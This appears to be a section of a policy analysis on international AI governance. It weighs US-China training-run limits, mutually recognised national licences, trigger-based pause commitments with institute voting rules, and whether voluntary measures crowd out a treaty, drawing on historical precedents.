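One mixed design would have the United States and China accept two or three binding limits and leave everything else to national laws and existing networks. They could report training runs above an agreed size, let each other's inspectors confirm the reports, and ban the release of weights for any model that a joint test finds could help someone make biological weapons. Other states with capable developers could join on the same terms. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, because its factories make the best chips but Beijing would not accept it as a party to a treaty.

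Small groups tend to reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. The later talks also covered far more subjects, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of size.

The two governments could start by defining an incident and naming the officials who would answer a warning. They could then exchange lists of large data centres and try one inspection in each country. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their dialogue would cover how to assess models before release and how to keep people in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum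 on military crisis communications.

This design would probably fail because competition would move to whatever the limits left out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and their navies then competed in cruisers. Japan, which had accepted a lower cap than the Americans and British, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A cap on training runs could likewise push developers towards reinforcement learning or secret military projects, and China might refuse any limit that locked in an American lead. Still, the naval treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, and that much restraint in frontier AI would be a large success.

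### National licences that other countries accept

Trager, Harack and colleagues propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that each state license its own developers and that a new international organisation certify the states. They suggest separate licences for developing and releasing models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Certified states would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. A product that met one certified state's rules could then enter the others' markets, which amounts to mutual recognition.

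Aviation already works much like this. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits each country's oversight of its airlines. If that oversight falls short, the American regulator can bar all of the country's airlines, and China and the EU have related policies. For AI, the main attraction is that a company would show its secrets to its own government's regulator instead of foreign inspectors. Certification could also require each state to put the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply to outsiders automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it.

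As first steps, Trager and colleagues suggest that leading regulators help other countries build similar agencies, that a small group of states start the scheme, and that governments agree on its structure within six months of a summit. Governments may not need a treaty, since they set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without one. But the International Civil Aviation Organization was created by a treaty, signed in 1944.

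Trager and colleagues warn that if one important state left, others could follow, and that rival powers might use the organisation to learn each other's secrets. They also assumed that states with advanced AI would soon license their developers, but neither the United States nor the EU has done so since 2023, so there are few licences for others to recognise. Because the scheme keeps foreign inspectors out of laboratories, Washington would have to trust a Chinese regulator's account of a Chinese developer. The scheme would work best among friendly countries, and it does not cover military AI.

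### Commitments that wait for a trigger

States could also sign agreements now whose duties take effect only after an agreed event. For example, if a test showed that a model could guide non-experts through making a dangerous virus, states might have to pause larger training runs for 90 days and open the records to inspectors. This suits governments that disagree about how near the danger is, because a government that expects the event never to happen gives up little by signing. Anthropic has made a similar offer as a company, to pause if its competitors verifiably do the same.

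An agreed trigger also reduces the uncertainty that made cooperation fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip games. States can know exactly which test result would oblige them to stop, even if they don't know where the danger begins.

The hard part is deciding who declares that the event has occurred. Suppose that each national institute has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm over a safe one, and that the institutes' mistakes are independent.

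| Who must find the model dangerous | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both the American and the Chinese institute | 64% | 1% |
| Either of them | 96% | 19% |
| Two out of three, including a neutral institute | 90% | 3% |

The two-out-of-three rule catches nearly as many dangerous models as letting either institute decide, with far fewer false alarms. It also prevents either government from blocking a finding or halting its rival on its own. A middle power with a good institute could therefore be more useful as the neutral tester than as a writer of its own rules. But the great powers would have to accept that they could be outvoted, and they may refuse.

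States could begin by choosing the tests and testers, then rehearse the whole procedure on an old model. The most likely failure is that the commitments never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and the treaty is still not in force. Even so, its members built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agreement could also fail if the state with the most to lose withdrew as soon as a model met the conditions.

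Leicht counts conditional commitments among the advance agreements he expects to fail, and would leave the proposals unsigned until a crisis. The choice between signing in advance and waiting matters less in the early stages, because both approaches need tests, a draft text and trained people beforehand.

### Whether partial measures crowd out a treaty

A government that has signed the Paris Declaration can tell worried voters that it has acted. If that relieves the pressure for anything stronger, separate arrangements could make a treaty less likely. Cihon and colleagues note that states sometimes move an issue to a forum with little power to relieve such pressure.

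Forests may be a case where a weak institution reduced the political will for a treaty. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit of 1992 and adopted non-binding principles instead. In 2000 they created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which cannot bind anybody, and there is still no global forest treaty. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes use such bodies as decoys. But the treaty talks failed before the forum existed, so the forum may be as much a result of weak political will as a cause of it.

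Supporters of separate arrangements reply that these build the parts of a later treaty. Their best-known example is trade, where the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and many smaller deals came together in the World Trade Organization in 1995, although Cihon and colleagues stress that this took decades. But the 1947 agreement already bound its members, so it is better evidence for starting with a small treaty than with voluntary promises.

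Trade in dangerous chemicals is a closer match. In 1989 two United Nations agencies began a voluntary scheme under which countries could refuse imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. The scheme had given them a tested procedure and a list of chemicals to start from. They were also regulating an ordinary trade, where much less was at stake than the balance of power.

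AI arrangements build on one another. The declaration published by Government.nl cites the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and the September Call as groundwork. A treaty could reuse the institutes' tests, a shared classification of incidents and a public register of results, all of which can begin without China's signature. Signatories could lower the risk of crowding out by setting a date to judge whether voluntary measures have worked and by inviting Chinese testers to joint exercises early, but the Paris Declaration includes neither step.

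Crowding out is not the main reason there is no treaty now. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, years before the safety institutes and company frameworks existed. The United States vetoed it at the G7, even though it would not have restrained anybody, and the talks moved to the OECD. Crowding out would be a greater danger if a later American government were undecided about a treaty and could cite voluntary arrangements as a reason to wait.
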